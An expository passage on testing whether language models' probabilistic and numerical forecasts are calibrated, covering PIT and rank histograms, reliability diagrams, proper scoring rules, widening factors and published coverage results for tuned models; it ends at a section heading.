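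If the model outputs only a few quantiles, they can serve as the bin edges. The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles make six bins. The table gives the shares for the lower three, and the upper three have the same shares in reverse order.

| Where the true value falls | Calibrated forecaster | Standard deviation half the right size |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 20.5% |
| From the 5th to the 25th | 20% | 16.3% |
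| From the 25th to the 50th | 25% | 13.2% |

These bins have unequal widths, so the height of each bar should be the bin's share of outcomes divided by its width. Otherwise a calibrated forecaster's histogram will have a hump. Counting outcomes by bin also avoids having to choose a shape for the tails.

### The missing histograms of language models

Searches of preprints and the web found no published PIT histogram for a language model, let alone one comparing a base model with its tuned version. Some may exist, but the PIT histogram, the standard plot for showing underdispersion, is clearly not in common use for language models.

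The closest match is a study by Renda and colleagues, who counted how many true values fell in each quarter of the models' stated distributions. This is in effect a PIT histogram with four bins. Too many true values fell in the lowest quarter, so the models tended to overestimate. The study did not include untuned versions of the models.

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of further training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to predict measurements such as a program's memory use or a molecule's solubility. It treated the model's repeated answers as its predictive distribution. Coverage of the 90% ranges differed from 90% by an average of 15 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, and by 42 points after reinforcement learning that rewarded each answer for a small squared error. Errors this large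 must come mainly from ranges that missed too often, since coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points. They remained even after a correction that rescaled the variances. But the starting model was already tuned, and neither kind of training used human preferences.

They also tracked how often the model's 12 sampled predictions included values on both sides of the true one. This is the share of outcomes that fall between the two end ranks of a rank histogram. A calibrated model should reach 11/13, or about 85%, so a higher figure is an improvement only up to that point.

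To compare a base model with its tuned version, a tester could ask both models the same 200 numerical questions nine times each, in separate runs with the same settings, and draw the two rank histograms side by side.

### Yes/no questions

The PIT is a poor tool for yes/no questions because a single probability fixes the whole distribution. There is no separate width to check, whereas a forecast for a numerical question can have the right centre and the wrong width.

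Gneiting and Ranjan proved that the randomised PIT for yes/no outcomes is uniform exactly when the forecasts are calibrated, but in practice the random number V adds noise that hides much of the miscalibration. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability of "yes" to each of 200 questions, and only 120 turn out "yes" instead of the expected 140. That shortfall is about three standard deviations. In a ten-bin PIT histogram, the same error appears as about 27 outcomes in each of three bins and 17 in each of the other seven, all within two standard deviations of the expected 20.

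A *reliability diagram* shows the error directly. The tester groups the forecasts by their stated probability, then plots the share of events that happened in each group against the group's average probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the forecasts are too extreme, the line is flatter than the diagonal, because events given 90% happen less often than that and events given 10% happen more often. If the forecasts are too cautious, the line is steeper. Researchers often plot the model's confidence in its chosen answer instead, and then overconfidence appears as points below the diagonal.

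Unlike PIT histograms, reliability diagrams for base and tuned models are available. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) asked models to predict outcomes such as a person's income bracket from survey data. The base models were underconfident, with probabilities close to 50%, while the tuned models were overconfident, with probabilities often near 0% or 100%. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) drew the diagrams for open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that instruction tuning led to overconfidence whichever instruction dataset the developers had used. Instruction tuning includes supervised fine-tuning, so the overconfidence need not come from preference training.

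The usual summary of a reliability diagram is the *expected calibration error*, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used to compare base and tuned models. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of questions in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|,

where *b* runs over the groups, *n_b* is the number of questions in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, 60 with 70% confidence and gets 45 right, and 40 with 55% confidence and gets 22 right. The gaps are 10, 5 and 0 percentage points, so the error is (100 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.05 + 0)/200 = 0.065.

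The absolute values remove the direction of the errors. In this example, overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second both raised the total. Average confidence minus overall accuracy keeps the sign, and here it is +0.035, so the model was overconfident on average.

Chance also pushes the expected calibration error above zero. With 20 questions in a group at 70% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy will differ from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if they use the same number of questions and the same grouping. A low value doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, since a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of zero.

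## How to score predictive distributions and measure excess narrowness

A *scoring rule* measures both the calibration and the informativeness of a model's forecasts, whereas histograms and calibration errors don't measure informativeness. It compares a predictive distribution with the outcome and gives a single penalty, which testers average over many questions. They can use the average to rank two models and, with some extra work, to find the factor by which a model's distributions are too narrow.

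### Why the score has to be proper

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score. The standard reference is *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007).

The *Brier score* of a yes/no forecast is (q − y)², where *q* is the reported probability of "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p*, the expected score is

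p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and (q − p)² is smallest at q = p, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. If p is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

Some natural-looking scores lack this property. Under a reward of one point per correct answer, the best policy in the heads-and-tails example was to give the likelier answer every time. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, point out that accuracy depends only on whether a probability is on the correct side of 50%. A model could replace every 70% with 99% without changing its accuracy, so accuracy can't reveal overconfidence.

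### Four proper scores

In the table, *y* is the outcome and lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery write the same scores with the opposite sign, so higher is better.

| Score | Formula | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², where oᵢ is 1 for the option that occurred and 0 for the others | Probabilities for listed options |
| Logarithmic score | −ln p(y) | Token probabilities, listed options, distributions with a density |
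| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx | Numerical forecasts, including quantiles and repeated draws |
| Interval score | (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from *y* to the range | Ranges from *l* to *u* at confidence 1 − α |

For a yes/no question, the sum in the table counts both options, so it equals twice (q − y)². Some papers report the sum and others report (q − y)² alone, so it helps to check which one a paper uses before comparing numbers.

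The logarithmic score is the log loss that developers use to train base models. It depends only on the probability, or probability density, that the forecast assigned to what happened. If one forecast's score is 1 lower than another's, it assigned the outcome about 2.7 times the probability or density.

The CRPS applies the Brier score to every possible threshold. For each number *x*, the forecast implies a probability that the true value is at most *x*, and the integral adds up the Brier scores of all these yes/no forecasts. The result has the same units as the quantity. If the forecast is a single number, it equals the absolute error. An equivalent formula is useful for repeated answers:

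CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast. The first part measures how far the draws are from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. For stated quantiles, testers can approximate the CRPS with the *weighted interval score*, which combines the scores of several ranges. Bosse and colleagues note that it splits into a penalty for width, one for predicting too high and one for predicting too low.

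The interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. If a model's 90% range for an average home price is 280 to 680, in thousands of dollars, the score is 400 when the true price lies inside. If the true price is 700, the range misses by 20. The penalty is 20 times the miss, so the score is 400 + 20 × 20 = 800. To see why this score is proper, suppose the model lowers the upper end by one unit. This reduces the width by one but raises the expected penalty by 20 times the probability that the price is above the range. The two changes cancel when that probability is 5%, which is the correct probability above a central 90% range.

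Coverage and average width can be misleading when considered separately. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose variability changes over time, and compared three ways of making 95% ranges. All three had close to 95% coverage. The ranges with the smallest average width, 3.79, had an interval score of 10.64 (lower is better), while the ranges from the true distribution had an average width of 4.00 and a score of 9.55. The narrower ranges had a smaller average width because they shrank to a single point when the process was most uncertain.

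### Scoring a forecast that is half as wide as it should be

In the worked example for the PIT histogram, outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the forecaster uses a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. For a normal forecast with the right mean and standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is

√(2/π) × √(1 + σ²) − σ/√π,

and the expected logarithmic score is ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + 1/(2σ²). The table gives these values and the expected interval score for a 90% range.

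| Standard deviation of the forecast | CRPS | Logarithmic score | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 0.610 | 2.23 | 6.27 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.564 | 1.42 | 4.13 |
| 2 (too wide) | 0.656 | 1.74 | 6.58 |

Halving the standard deviation raises the CRPS by 8% and the interval score by 52%. Percentages mean little for the logarithmic score because its zero point depends on the units. This score rises by 0.81, so the correct forecast typically gave the outcome about 2.2 times as much density as the narrowed one.

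The scores respond so differently because their penalties grow at different rates as the outcome gets farther from the forecast. Suppose the outcome is 3. The CRPS is 2.72 for the narrow forecast and 2.44 for the correct one, because far from the forecast it grows only about as fast as the distance. The logarithmic score contains the squared error divided by the variance, so it is 18.2 for the narrow forecast and 5.4 for the correct one. The interval score also grows linearly, but 20 times as fast as the distance, and is 45.2 for the narrow forecast and 30.4 for the correct one. If the outcome is 0, the narrow forecast does better on all three scores, so an overconfident forecaster can outscore a well-calibrated one on a handful of questions with unsurprising answers.

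The CRPS also penalizes doubling the standard deviation twice as much as halving it, while the logarithmic score penalizes doubling less than half as much as halving. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved a similar result for yes/no events. If two forecasts differ from the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the more cautious one has the better expected logarithmic score, while their expected Brier scores are equal. With a true probability of 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.25, but their expected logarithmic scores are 0.69 and 0.76. Bosse and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for cases such as hospital bed capacity, where it is better to be too cautious than too confident.

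A poor score does not by itself show that a distribution is too narrow, because distributions that are too wide and calibrated forecasts based on little information also score badly. The forecaster who cannot see the signal, and so uses a variance of 2, has an expected CRPS of 0.80. A forecaster who sees the signal but uses a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a better CRPS, 0.61, despite being badly overconfident. The forecaster who cannot see the signal is better on the other two scores, with a logarithmic score of 1.77 against 2.23 and an interval score of 5.83 against 6.27.

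### Splitting a score into three parts

To find out why one model scores better than another, a tester can split the average score. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, trace the idea to Murphy, who split the Brier score in 1973. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' notation,

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

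Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version answer the same 200 yes/no questions, half of which turn out "yes". Each model gives "yes" a high probability on 100 questions and a low probability on the rest.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 70% and 30% | 90% and 10% |
| Share that turned out "yes" | 70% and 30% | 80% and 20% |
| Average Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |
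| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the tuned model, the tester first replaces each stated probability with the observed share for its group, so 90% becomes 80% and 10% becomes 20%. The average score falls from 0.17 to 0.16, and this improvement of 0.01 is the miscalibration. The tester then replaces every forecast with the overall share of 50%. The resulting score of 0.25 is the uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. Discrimination is the gap between 0.25 and 0.16, and measures how well the model's forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

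The tuned model has a better score but worse calibration. Fine-tuning made it both better informed and overconfident, and the added information improved the score more than the overconfidence worsened it. A tester who looked only at the average score would miss the overconfidence.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score can be split this way. But forecasts can have high discrimination and still be wrong. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong has the maximum possible discrimination under Murphy's split, because anyone who knew the pattern could reverse the forecasts and be right every time.

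The calculation is harder when almost every stated probability is different, because there are no natural groups. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that an arbitrary choice of groups can matter a lot. With 86 rainfall forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced drastically different reliability diagrams. They instead let the data determine the groups, by sorting the forecasts and merging neighbors whenever a higher probability goes with a lower observed share. This fit uses the same outcomes that the tester is scoring, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show a little miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues extend the method to the CRPS, where the whole distributions differ from question to question.

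None of the three parts shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the tuned model had assigned probabilities of 70% and 30%, its miscalibration would still have been 0.01, but it would have been underconfident.

### Finding the best widening factor

A tester can check whether a model's distributions are too narrow by widening them and seeing whether the score improves. The test should use questions that nobody used to train or adjust the model.

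1. Choose a factor *k* and stretch each distribution around its median, so that each quantile moves to *k* times its original distance from the median.
2. Compute the average score of the stretched distributions.
3. Repeat for many values of *k*, both above and below 1, and find the one with the best score.
4. Check on a separate set of questions that this factor really improves the score.

A best factor above 1 means the distributions were too narrow, and one below 1 means they were too wide. In the worked example, the best factor is 2 under the CRPS, the logarithmic score and the interval score, because doubling the predicted standard deviation of 0.5 gives the correct value of 1.

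Stretching a distribution of prices or other positive quantities can produce negative values. If a home price has a median of 420 and a 5th percentile of 280, stretching the distribution around its median by a factor of 4 would move the 5th percentile to −140. Stretching the logarithms instead moves it to 420 × (280/420)⁴, or about 83.

With normal forecasts and the logarithmic score, no search is necessary. The best factor satisfies

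k² = average of ((y − m)/s)²,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of each forecast. In the worked example, the average squared error is 1 and s² is 0.25, so k² is 4. With 200 independent questions, the standard error of *k* is about 0.1, so the test would easily detect a factor of 2 but could miss one of 1.1.

For listed options, the tester instead finds the temperature *T* that gives the model's probabilities the best score. A best temperature above 1 means the probabilities were too concentrated. The tuned model in the table has a best temperature of about 1.58, which turns 90% into 80%, while the base model's is 1. Temperatures and widening factors are on different scales. Raising a normal density to the power 1/*T* multiplies its standard deviation by √T, so a widening factor of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 4.

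Gneiting and Raftery ran this kind of test on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the average of five runs of a weather model, with the runs' standard deviation multiplied by a factor. The best factor was above 1 under every proper score, so the forecasts were too narrow without it. It was 1.62 for the CRPS, 1.72 for the 90% interval score and 2.41 for the logarithmic score. They attribute the high logarithmic value to cases in which the five runs nearly agreed, which made the standard deviation tiny and the logarithmic penalty for any miss huge.

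They also tried two improper scores. One scores a forecast by the density it gave to the outcome, and the factor that scored best was 0.05. A tester using this score would have concluded that these overconfident forecasts should be 20 times narrower.

Part of the weather forecasts' apparent narrowness came from having only five runs. The standard deviation of five draws is often too small by chance, and their average is slightly off. Formulas in Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, make it possible to calculate the effect. If the draws and the outcome come from the same normal distribution, the best factor under the logarithmic score should be 1, but it is 1.55 with five draws, 1.19 with ten and 1.03 with 50. The same thing will happen when a tester fits normal distributions to a language model's repeated answers. With *n* independent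 draws per question, and *n* greater than 3, the correction that follows from their formulas is

k² = (n − 3)/(n − 1) × average of ((y − m)/s)² − 1/n.

A factor above 1 doesn't show why the distributions are too narrow for the model's errors. If the model's standard deviation is right but its mean is one standard deviation too high on half the questions and one too low on the rest, the best factor under the logarithmic score is 1.41. Widening the distributions by that factor improves the score, but correcting the means would improve it more.

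Opposite errors can also cancel in a pooled factor, as they do in a histogram. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.45, the pooled factor is 1.06, but separate factors for the two halves would be 1.33 and 0.69. It's therefore best to fit a separate factor for each subject.

Testers can cherry-pick a measure that favors their conclusion. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results about whether the same adjustment had improved a model's calibration. A tester should therefore choose the score before seeing the results. The conclusion is much safer if the CRPS and the logarithmic score both give a factor well above 1 than if only one does.

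### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Some questions are much harder than others, so scores vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the model. Giving both models the same questions and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of this variation.

Suppose the base model's forecasts in the worked example have the correct standard deviation of 1 and the tuned model's have 0.5. The expected difference in CRPS is 0.046. If each model answered its own set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.047, so the tester could easily miss the difference. If both models answered the same 200 questions, the standard error would be only 0.009. The reduction is this large because the two models have identical central estimates, and it will be smaller in practice.

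A *paired bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty from the data. The tester draws 200 times at random from the 200 questions, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps both models' scores. The tester averages the differences between those scores, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as a confidence interval. Here it would run from about 0.03 to 0.06. As with histograms, the tester should resample related questions as whole groups.

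A difference in scores doesn't show whether fine-tuning narrowed the distributions, because the tuned model may also know more or less than the base model. To test for narrowing, the tester can find the best widening factor for each model in every bootstrap sample and divide the tuned model's factor by the base model's. If the factors are 1.2 for the base model and 2.0 for the tuned one, both models' distributions are too narrow, and the ratio is 1.67. If the confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 1, the tuned model's distributions are narrower relative to its errors than the base model's were. As with histograms, the tester needs the average widths to tell whether the distributions shrank or the errors grew.

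Both models must have answered every question in the comparison. Bosse and colleagues advise against comparing forecasters who have answered fewer than half the questions, since they may have few or no questions in common. A model that answers more than half will still look better than it should if it refuses the hardest ones.

### Errors that the scoring itself can introduce

Calculating the CRPS from only a few draws makes it too high, and the increase is larger for wide distributions. The spread term in the usual formula averages the distance over all pairs of draws, including each draw paired with itself at a distance of zero, so it underestimates the spread. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, notes that the usual formula therefore rewards overconfidence. In the worked example with five draws per question, the narrow forecast scores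 better than the correct one, with an expected score of 0.666 against 0.677. The correct forecast scores better only with seven or more draws.

The *fair CRPS* solves this by leaving out the self-pairs:

(1/n) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2n(n − 1)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different draws. It is unbiased for any number of draws above one, provided the draws are independent. Draws that a model writes in a single reply may not be. If the model spaces them out more evenly than chance would, the credit for spread will be too large and the score too good. Roberts found a related problem in weather forecasting, where some methods adjust each draw using the average of all of them. Training such a method to minimize the fair score made its forecasts too wide.

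The Brier score has a similar bias. If a model answers "yes" with probability *p*, using the share of "yes" answers in *n* runs in place of *p* adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected score. This increase is largest when *p* is 50% and zero when the model always gives the same answer, so the bias favors more concentrated models. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1) from the score, where *s* is the observed share, removes the bias.

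An option that never appears in the sample has an estimated probability of zero, so its penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite if it is correct. Testers can avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but the result then depends on that number. With 50 runs and four options, if the correct option never appeared, adding 0.5 to each count gives a penalty of 4.6, and adding 0.1 gives 6.2. The Brier score doesn't need this adjustment.

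Fitting a normal distribution to the answers also avoids infinite penalties, but it biases the score in the opposite direction from the usual CRPS formula. Siegert and colleagues found that the fitted distribution's expected logarithmic score is best when the draws are more spread out than the outcomes. They also found that, with five draws, this score is more than 0.5 worse than that of the distribution the draws came from.

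Another problem is that a forecaster can exploit the logarithmic score when the true values can only be certain numbers, such as whole percentages, but the forecasts are continuous densities. Placing tall, extremely thin spikes of density on the possible values improves the score. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting competition in 2005. This trick doesn't work on the CRPS, because the CRPS uses cumulative probabilities.

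The CRPS and the interval score have the same units as the quantity, so questions with large numbers dominate the average. If 199 questions have a CRPS near 1 and one question about a company's revenue has a CRPS of 10,000, the average is about 51 and depends almost entirely on the revenue question. The tester can take logarithms of both the forecasts and the true values before scoring, which makes the errors relative. Taking logarithms doesn't affect comparisons under the logarithmic score, because it shifts both models' scores on a question by the same amount. Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, so the tester can instead divide these by a typical size fixed before any forecasts come in, such as the standard deviation of past values.

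## Testing the numerical ranges that models state

Several research groups have asked models for ranges or full distributions on hundreds of numerical questions and recorded where the true values fell. They tested fine-tuned models but not the matching base models, so their results can show that the stated distributions are too narrow given where the true values fell, but not that preference fine-tuning narrowed them.

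### How often the ranges contain the true value

Epstein and colleagues built the FermiEval benchmark in 2025 from 1,000 estimation questions used in the Science Olympiad, a school competition. They used half the questions to fit corrections and half to test models. The model answers with two whole-number powers of ten, such as 13 and 15 for a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of xAI's Grok. Their 99% ranges contained about 65% of the answers on average. This shortfall is more striking because the endpoints are rounded to whole powers of ten, so a well-calibrated model's 99% ranges should contain at least 99% of the answers, and usually more.

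The answer key contains mistakes, however. It gives about 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. A penny is 19 millimetres across and the state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres, so the true number is around 4 × 10¹⁴, and a model that answered 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would be right but count as a miss. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the shortfall. When Epstein and colleagues built 99% ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, the ranges contained 90% of the key's answers, so at most a tenth of those answers can lie far outside the values to which that model gives much probability.

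Qin and Andriushchenko generated the forecasting questions in *QuantSightBench* from news about outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. Models could search about 320,000 articles dated from January to August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, a well-calibrated model's coverage would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance can't explain even the smallest shortfall from 90%. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer, and models released since the benchmark appeared in April 2026 may do better still.

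Coverage was far lower in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, which asked 11 models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. One prompt asks for the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness and "a 95% confidence interval". The phrase could mean the survey's margin of error, which is only about 1.4 points for a share of 40% among 5,000 people. The estimates were also poor. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were off by about 90% or more, and a range around an estimate that far off has to be very wide to contain the true value.

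A later test, *Predictive Credit* (2026), asked for forecasts of the results of machine-learning experiments, with different amounts of explanation in the prompt.

| Test | Confidence requested | True values inside the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| FermiEval | 99% | about 65% on average |
| *QuantSightBench* | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and reasoning effort |
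| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 45.8% to 53.5%, depending on the prompt |

### What happens when the requested confidence rises

A model whose beliefs follow a normal distribution should make its 99% range about 1.57 times as wide as its 90% range. In FermiEval, asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained 63% of the answers, its 95% ranges contained 59%, and its 99% ranges contained 64%.

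Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation that they call the *perception tunnel*. Suppose a model has inferred a distribution *F* from everything it knows. Each time someone asks a question, the model works with only a slice of *F*, which starts at a random point and holds a share β of the probability. It treats this slice as the whole distribution. Asked for a 90% range, it gives the middle 90% of the slice, which holds only 0.9β of the probability in *F*. If *F* itself is calibrated, then at confidence 1 − α,

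coverage = β × (1 − α).

Coverage can then never exceed β, whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. With β = 0.65, the formula gives 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% for the three levels. These values are fairly close to GPT-4o-mini's results, given a standard error of about two points on 500 questions.

The match is weak evidence for the theory, which Epstein and colleagues introduce as an assumption. A model that is perfectly calibrated on 65% of questions, but whose ranges always miss on the other 35%, would also have coverage of 0.65 × (1 − α), so no coverage curve could distinguish it from a model with a perception tunnel. Coverage would also stay flat if a model gave much the same range whatever percentage the prompt mentioned.

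Asking the same question many times could separate these explanations. If each run uses a different slice, the ranges should vary between runs. For 90% ranges and β = 0.65, the lower ends would be spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of *F*. The 5th percentile of those lower ends is the 5th percentile of *F*, since 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5. Likewise, the 95th percentile of the upper ends is the 95th percentile of *F*, so a tester could recover the model's full 90% range without knowing β. Pooling ranges this way would not correct a model that was badly wrong about a question. Epstein and colleagues proved the result but reported no experiment testing it. A successful experiment would still not show whether the tunnel came from fine-tuning.

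When Qin and Andriushchenko asked the larger models in *QuantSightBench* (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, all three did widen their ranges as the level rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall in coverage grew. Normal distributions that are too narrow by a constant factor would not produce this pattern. For example, a forecaster with the right mean and 0.7 times the right standard deviation would have coverage of 63%, 75% and 83%, so the shortfall would shrink from 17 points to 12. The models must have made extreme errors more often than such distributions would produce. A perception tunnel would fit this pattern, as would a share of questions on which the models were badly wrong.

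When the prompt left out the confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Users who ask for "a range" without naming a percentage will therefore tend to get ranges that miss the true value about a third of the time.

### Large numbers, longer reasoning and search

Coverage in *QuantSightBench* was lower for larger quantities. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10. For values above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several.

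Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale, but sorting the questions by their true values exaggerates the pattern. An unexpectedly large outcome is more likely both to exceed the stated range and to land in the top group, so coverage in that group would be somewhat low even for a calibrated forecaster. Sorting by the median, which the prompts also asked for, would avoid this problem. It would probably not remove the whole decline in coverage, because the groups differ by factors of ten or more. Some misses may also come from models confusing units with millions, and these would be weak evidence about the models' uncertainty.

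Longer reasoning helped some models. The table shows the coverage of models' 90% ranges at three levels of reasoning effort, when the models received background information but could not search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

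Only Opus 4.5 improved much, and it was still more than 17 points short. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, more effort widened the ranges without significantly changing coverage. Two models that did no extended reasoning were about as overconfident as the rest, so extended reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause.

The effect of search is less clear. Qin and Andriushchenko report that it helped weaker open-weight models, such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, the most. But with search, the ranges from GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 contained 74.6% and 68.0% of true values, less than with background information alone at any effort setting. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the articles raising the models' confidence more than their accuracy.

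Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. The models decided when to stop and probably searched longer on harder questions, so this drop doesn't show that searching did harm. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* compared answers to the same questions with and without web search, and found that search increased Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. That experiment used only 25 questions from each dataset and measured accuracy rather than coverage.

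### Do the ranges widen on harder questions?

A forecaster who knows which questions are hard will give wider ranges on those. Qin and Andriushchenko looked for this by comparing the width of each range with the error of its midpoint, both divided by the true value. In every model, ranges with larger errors tended to be wider.

Part of this relationship is built into the calculation, because the width and the error are both divided by the true value. For a range from 80 to 120, the relative width is 0.8 and the relative error is 1 if the true value is 50, but they are 0.2 and 0.5 if it is 200. Relative width therefore rises with relative error even though the model's range is the same. *OpenEstimate*, by Renda and colleagues, instead used rank correlations between a model's uncertainty and its errors. Uncertainty predicted error well for health statistics, but not reliably for salaries or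 company finance.

Wider ranges help little if the extra width goes to the wrong questions. In one comparison in *Predictive Credit*, the average range for accuracy forecasts doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. If the errors were roughly normal and the central estimates stayed the same, doubling every range would have raised coverage to about 90%. Much of the added width must have gone to ranges that already contained the result or to ranges that still missed it.

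### Overestimation or narrowness?

Coverage alone can't distinguish narrow ranges from biased estimates. The quartile counts from Renda and colleagues can help, since they amount to a four-bin PIT histogram. Of the 178 statistics in *OpenEstimate*, 43 concerned salaries, 61 company finance and 74 health. The models included GPT-4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B.

The table shows what such a histogram would look like for several invented forecasters, when outcomes follow a standard normal distribution.

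| Forecaster | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 43% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Standard deviation half the right size | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% |
| Mean too high by 0.5 and standard deviation half the right size | 56% | 13% | 11% | 20% |
| Mean too high by 1 and standard deviation twice the right size | 36% | 48% | 15% | 1% |

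In all three subjects, more than 25% of the true values fell in the lowest quarter. This is good evidence of overestimation but reveals little about width, because the biased forecasters have too many true values in that quarter whether their distributions are too narrow, too wide or the right width.

Company finance is the clearest case of narrowness, because too many true values fell in the highest quarter of the models' distributions as well as the lowest. A constant overestimate would have emptied the highest quarter. Even if the estimates were much too high for some companies and much too low for others, the distributions were too narrow for the errors the models made. Even for the best models, two standard deviations on either side of the mean did not cover 80% of the true values, and it took about three. In a normal distribution 1.28 are enough, so the stated standard deviations were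 too small by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.3.

The stated uncertainty was more realistic for salaries. The models overestimated there too, but Renda and colleagues call them reasonably well calibrated compared with estimates from five random job postings. With only 43 salary statistics, the share in each quarter has a standard error of nearly seven points, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on more questions. The salary estimates were not very accurate, however. Those from o4-mini were closer to the true average than a five-posting estimate only 39% of the time, compared with 60% in the equivalent test for company finance and 70% for health.

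The direction of bias also depends on the test. The models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* underestimated US health statistics, giving a median estimate of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Many of their ranges on that test must have missed the true value because the estimates were poor.

*CausalDS* (2026) separates the two problems more directly. It gave 12 models data to analyse and asked for 95% ranges for the size of a causal effect. Every model's coverage was below 95%. In 72% of the misses, both the model's estimate and the middle of its range were within 25% of the true effect, so the range was in about the right place but too narrow. In the other misses, the estimate was further off. The 25% limit is somewhat arbitrary, since an error of 20% may be large when the data are precise. Still, this is the strongest sign that narrow ranges are a separate problem from inaccurate estimates,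 at least when the model has data to analyse.

Together, these tests strongly suggest that tuned models usually state ranges too narrow for the size of their errors. The tests don't support applying one correction to all subjects. Doubling the widths would help with company finance but could make the salary distributions too wide.

### Numerical tests that include base models

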